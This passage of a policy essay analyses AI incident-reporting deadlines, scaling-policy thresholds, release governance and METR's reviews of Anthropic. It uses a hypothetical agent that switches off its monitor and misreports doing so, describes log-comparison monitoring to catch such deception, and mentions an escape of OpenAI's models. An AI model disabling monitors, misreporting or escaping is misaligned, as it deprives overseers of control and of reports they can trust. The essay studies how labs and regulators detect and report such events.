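The state laws count four situations as critical safety incidents, and only one, deception of the developer, could cover this event. Whether it does depends on whether the agent was in a test designed to provoke such behaviour and whether the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

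Engineers can detect deception by an agent with software that compares the agent's reports with a log of its commands and sends an alert when they don't match. The agent must not be able to edit that log. The lab can also label every run as a test or as ordinary work before it starts, to show whether a deception happened in a test. A label added later is weak evidence, because by then the lab has a reason to call the run a test.

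Engineers may disagree about whether an event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. One may see a harmless shortcut, while another sees a sign that the agent would hide worse things. The lab can write a severity scale in advance that, for example, presumes an event is reportable if the agent had access to model weights. It can also name who will apply the scale, such as a safety engineer and a lawyer who don't answer to the team running the agent.

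Now suppose an analyst reads the week's alerts every Monday morning.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 10:00 | The agent switches off the monitor and misreports it |
| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | 72 hours have passed since the event |
| Monday 8 March, 09:00 | The analyst reads the alert |
| Wednesday 10 March, 15:00 | The safety engineer and the lawyer decide that the event is reportable |
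| Wednesday 10 March, 17:00 | The lab sends its report |
| Thursday 11 March, 09:00 | 72 hours have passed since the analyst read the alert |
| Wednesday 17 March | 15 days have passed since the event |
| Tuesday 23 March | 15 days have passed since the analyst read the alert |

If the clock starts at the event, the lab meets a 15-day limit with almost a week to spare but misses a 72-hour limit by more than five days. If it starts when the analyst reads the alert, the lab has taken 56 hours and meets both limits.

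If a lab must report an event within 72 hours of when it happens, and needs 56 hours to decide and report, an alert can wait only 16 hours, so somebody has to read alerts on weekends too. If the limit runs from discovery instead, the time an alert spends unread doesn't count, and a lab that checked its logs once a year would still report on time.

Under the state laws, the time limit for reporting an incident starts at or near its discovery. In Illinois, it starts when the lab learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the 72 hours from that point or from a formal determination. A lab's lawyers should plan for the earlier date. The lab might argue that it can choose the later one, but that reading would let it extend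 the deadline by postponing a meeting.

These rules leave open whether the lab "learned" the facts on 2 March, when its software raised the alert, or on 8 March, when a person read it. American export rules treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a regulator might make a similar argument about a queue of unread alerts. If the lab learned the facts on 2 March, the New York deadline passed on 5 March. Whether the lab needs staff on duty at weekends therefore depends on how its lawyers interpret "learned".

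Labs can discover safety failures late. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. The gap may not have been a reportable incident, but a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have pushed anyone to find it sooner.

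When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a lab must disclose it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, so the 56 hours would be far too long. The lab therefore needs a way for one person on duty to report without waiting for a meeting. This is easier because California and New York initially require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The lab can amend the report later.

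The EU requires more. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, a lab has to report a death within 10 days of learning of its model's involvement, and serious harm to health or property within 15. It has to update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The chapter warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a lab becomes aware of an incident. In the example, a lab that overwrote detailed logs after five days would have lost the record of 2 March before the analyst looked.

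Signatories keep their incident records for at least five years. The useful records are the original log, the time somebody first opened the alert, the decision, and the reasons for it. The lab should also record its reasons when it decides not to report, because a regulator has the most reason to check those decisions.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Unlike an incident report, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is meant to work before something goes wrong. It requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic describes the policy as a successful "forcing function", a public goal that got teams to do safety work they might otherwise have put off for commercial reasons.

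The best example of a safety duty built into engineering work is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for model weights. Anthropic first used them when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would cross its threshold of significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. The threshold seems to have changed the product, although the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

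The release also shows the weakness of a threshold that a company sets for itself. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because it considered that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company about to release a product is badly placed to judge it.

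The hardest threshold to define has been the one for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Version | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: it can fully automate entry-level AI research, or it can dramatically speed up the rate of progress |
| February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
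| July 2026 | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI, with further acceleration likely |

Anthropic also revised the wording in April 2026. The July version gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

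Under the July revision, the threshold would also not be crossed if AI tools did a great deal of the research but progress stayed constant because other sources of improvement had run out. The earlier wording had left this case unclear. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had earlier committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. Its commitments to delay now apply when it has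 a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety.

The new version also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". The argument about competitors is reasonable, but the ASL-3 threshold got results because a release depended on it, whereas missing a roadmap goal would only cause Anthropic some embarrassment.

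Anthropic still has one firm duty when a model crosses the research threshold. If a risk report covers the model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give an external reviewer access to that information.

### Who can hold back a release

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders, conducts the company's main safety review. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive or his designee makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

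At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being just as risky. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy assigns similar reviews to internal councils.

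Anthropic's officer shares the decision with the chief executive, while OpenAI's group only advises. Neither is as independent of the business as regulators expect a bank's model validators to be. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it "critical" for cybersecurity, but its policy allows the release of a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough, so this doesn't prove that the review process failed. A count of the releases that reviewers delayed or changed would be better evidence, but neither company appears to publish one.

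A safety check at release comes too late for risks that arise while a lab uses a model internally. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) proposes lighter tests at earlier points: whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access. Engineers could build these tests into the training and permission systems, so that a new team can't use the model until the test has run.

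### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has checked Anthropic's judgments twice this year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

For the August report, METR had much more direct access to evidence. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That makes METR more independent than Guidehouse, the firm Meta paid to check its housing ads.

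The public version of the August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

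METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold when Anthropic assessed them.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Because the estimates vary so much, applying a threshold of a twofold speedup would take judgement, as applying the word "reasonable" does, whereas anyone can check the processing limit on Nvidia's chips from a data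 sheet.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have prompted the statement, but so may the filing process. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so securities lawyers have good reason to settle a question that a risk report can hedge on.

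METR had no power to stop a release or publish everything it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could say that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its conclusion without seeing much of the basis for it.

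### Laws that require a plan

The new state laws mostly require labs to write a plan and follow it, an approach regulators have used before. The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out its theory in a 2003 article, *Management-Based Regulation*. A government that wants less pollution can tell factories which equipment to install, limit their emissions, or make each factory study its own processes and plan improvements. Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning rules suit cases where companies differ too much for one technical rule and the government can't easily measure the result. They also warned that companies know more than the regulator and may plan for their own benefit, so someone has to check on them.

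The point about measurement applies very well to frontier AI, because nobody can directly measure the risk that a model will help cause a catastrophe.

Fourteen American states required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals, generally without obliging them to carry out the plans. In 2007, the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants covered by these laws. The effect faded and was no longer detectable after about six years.

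This is encouraging evidence that required paperwork can change what companies do. It is limited because the plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from others in ways the comparison missed. The effect may have faded because factories ran out of cheap improvements, in which case the laws did most of what they could, or because managers started copying out last year's plan.

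### Where the comparison breaks down

Bennear could count pounds of chemicals every year, but catastrophes are rare enough that a law could fail for a decade without anyone noticing. Even if labs released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for data leaks. The state laws don't require labs to report near misses, and the EU Code calls for reporting them only when they are connected to a serious incident.

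A factory saves money when it wastes fewer chemicals, so a plan to reduce waste can uncover changes that managers want to make anyway. Some safety work pays off in the same way, since customers dislike agents that misreport what they have done. But a test that delays a release by a month mostly costs the lab money.

Safety tests are also much less mature than pollution measurements. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the next threshold, but dropped the figure in 2024 because the science could not support a precise one. By August 2026, its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish them, so a lab could follow its plan exactly and still learn little about how dangerous its models are.

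Finally, the people who must meet the standard also write much of it. The EU Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that goes beyond best practice, and it defines best practice as what the developers of these models accept. The experts who led the drafting expected the Code to cover only 5 to 15 companies. If those companies all adopt a weak test, that test becomes best practice, and the law requires only something better than it.

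### Do formal duties freeze practice?

Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy is evidence that detailed requirements can work badly. The first version required comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this schedule made teams run frequent tests instead of thorough ones and left less time to develop better methods, so it changed the interval to six months. It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Anthropic could correct these mistakes by issuing a new version of its policy, but if the three-month schedule had been law, a legislature would have had to change it.

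The state laws leave most details, such as test schedules and thresholds, to the labs. A lab can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The EU Code also accepts alternative methods that a developer can show to be at least as safe. But labs can't change what the statutes themselves fix, such as the incident definition that left out the escape of OpenAI's models in July.

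Flexibility could also let a lab move a threshold just before its model reached it, publish a plausible reason a month later and remain within the law. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The latest took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models METR reviewed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and METR thought the models might have crossed it even after the change. An outside verifier could guard against such moves by testing each new model against the previous wording as well as the current one.
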